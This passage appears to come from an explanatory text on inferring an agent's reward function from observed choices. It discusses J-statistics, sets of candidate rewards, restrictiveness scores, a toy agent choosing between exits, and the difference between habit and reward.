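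The example also shows why Andrews, Chen and Tecchio want researchers to report the J-statistic. The estimated reward for a would be 1 if all the weight went to the open exit and 0 if it all went to the bricked-up exit. They prove that, when a model's errors are about as large as the sampling error, reweighting can move an estimate across an interval whose width is proportional to √J. By choosing the weights, a dishonest researcher could reject any particular value with a t-statistic of at least √J, or about 3.4 here. Only 3 of the 36 papers they reviewed reported J-statistics or tests based on them. Their proof covers reweighting the same facts but not switching to different ones, which Andrews and Sanders found could also move estimates a long way.

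Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2018), in *On the Informativeness of Descriptive Statistics for Structural Estimates*, propose a related measure, Δ, which is the share of an estimate's sampling variation that a few simple statistics account for. If a reader who doubts the whole model comes to accept the part that links those statistics to the answer, the largest possible bias from small errors in the model is multiplied by √(1 − Δ). When Δ = 0.75, this maximum falls by half. In one application, they examine a structural estimate of the effects of redesigning Mexico's school payments, using the differences between villages that received the money and villages that did not as the simple statistics.

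A low J-statistic does not prove that the inferred goal is right, since a model with the wrong goal can still match all the facts. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio also raise the more basic difficulty that a preference parameter specific to one formula may have no true value if that formula is wrong. The effect of a tax on sales, by contrast, has a true value whether or not the model is correct.

### Keeping every reward function that fits

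Analysts can also keep the whole set of candidate reward functions instead of choosing one. All the candidates are shaped versions of the log π reward, so varying the shaping function h generates the set. In the building, the reward for leaving through the exit can be any amount x, as long as the reward for a is 1 − x higher than the reward for b. If the analyst assumes that neither x nor 1 − x is negative, x lies between 0 and 1, and the agent will choose a between 50 and 73.1 per cent of the time after the exit closes. If the exit instead stays open and leaving earns an extra reward of 0.5, every candidate predicts that the agent will choose a 81.8 per cent of the time.

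The set of candidate goals can also guide decisions. Suppose someone could reopen a bricked-up exit for the agent. Depending on which candidate is correct, this would be worth between 0 and 0.62 units to the agent. Reopening the exit is therefore safe if it requires giving up nothing, but the records are not enough to justify giving up 0.3 units for it. With limited data, the analyst also has to allow for error in π, and Villin and colleagues derive confidence sets that do this.

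An extra assumption can narrow the set of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. The researchers assumed that quitting a story gives a reward of zero, then used the estimated preferences to recommend making weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones. If the assumption were wrong, it would select the wrong reward function. The fiction platform could therefore check whether the pricing advice would change if quitting had some value, for example because readers enjoy starting another story.

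Reporting a set that contains both reward functions prevents the analyst from acting as though the data had distinguished between them. It does not protect against a wrong choice rule, because the true reward function may then lie outside the set.

### Could the theory have fitted anything?

A good fit means little if the theory would have fitted any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's restrictiveness measure scores a theory by its error on artificial data, so a theory that can fit everything scores 0. Analysts can also apply this measure to theories of goals.

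Suppose artificial agents choose option a with random probabilities, drawn separately for the open and bricked-up exit, and the naive model always predicts 50 per cent. For the open exit alone, a theory that only the exit carries a reward and a theory that only option a carries a reward can each match any agent. Both have a restrictiveness of 0, so their perfect fit to the real agent was no evidence for either. Over both conditions, each theory removes half of the naive model's squared error for the artificial agents, which gives it a restrictiveness of 0.5. Although the theories are equally restrictive, the exit theory removes all of the naive model's error for the real agent, while the option a theory removes only half.

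More environments also make it possible to test a theory that puts no limits on the reward function. With 100 states and five actions, a reward function has 500 entries. One environment provides 400 independent choice probabilities, which such a theory can always match. Two environments provide 800, and the theory cannot match most combinations of them. A score for how much a theory rules out depends on how the analyst generates the artificial data, and a theory that rules out a lot can still be wrong.

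### A habit that never changes

If the agent had instead kept choosing *a* 73.1 per cent of the time after the exit closed, the calculation for two environments would give a reward of 1 for *a* and 0 for the exit. No other rewards fit under the softmax. But the agent might choose *a* out of habit and get no reward from it. A habit that adds 1 to the log-ratio of the two choices predicts the same behaviour as a reward of 1 for *a*, whether the exit is open or closed.

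In a similar test in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with an injection that caused sickness. When the rats were tested without pellets, those that had earned 100 in training pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much. The experiment shows that the 500-pellet group was no longer pressing to get the sugar, but not whether those rats had come to like pressing the lever or did it automatically.

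Observing more choices would not settle whether the agent values action a or takes it only out of habit, for the same reason as with Bob and his cigarettes. Even if the agent paid to keep a available, the payment could be part of the habit. The difference still matters to anyone who could remove a, because losing it would harm the agent only if the agent values it.
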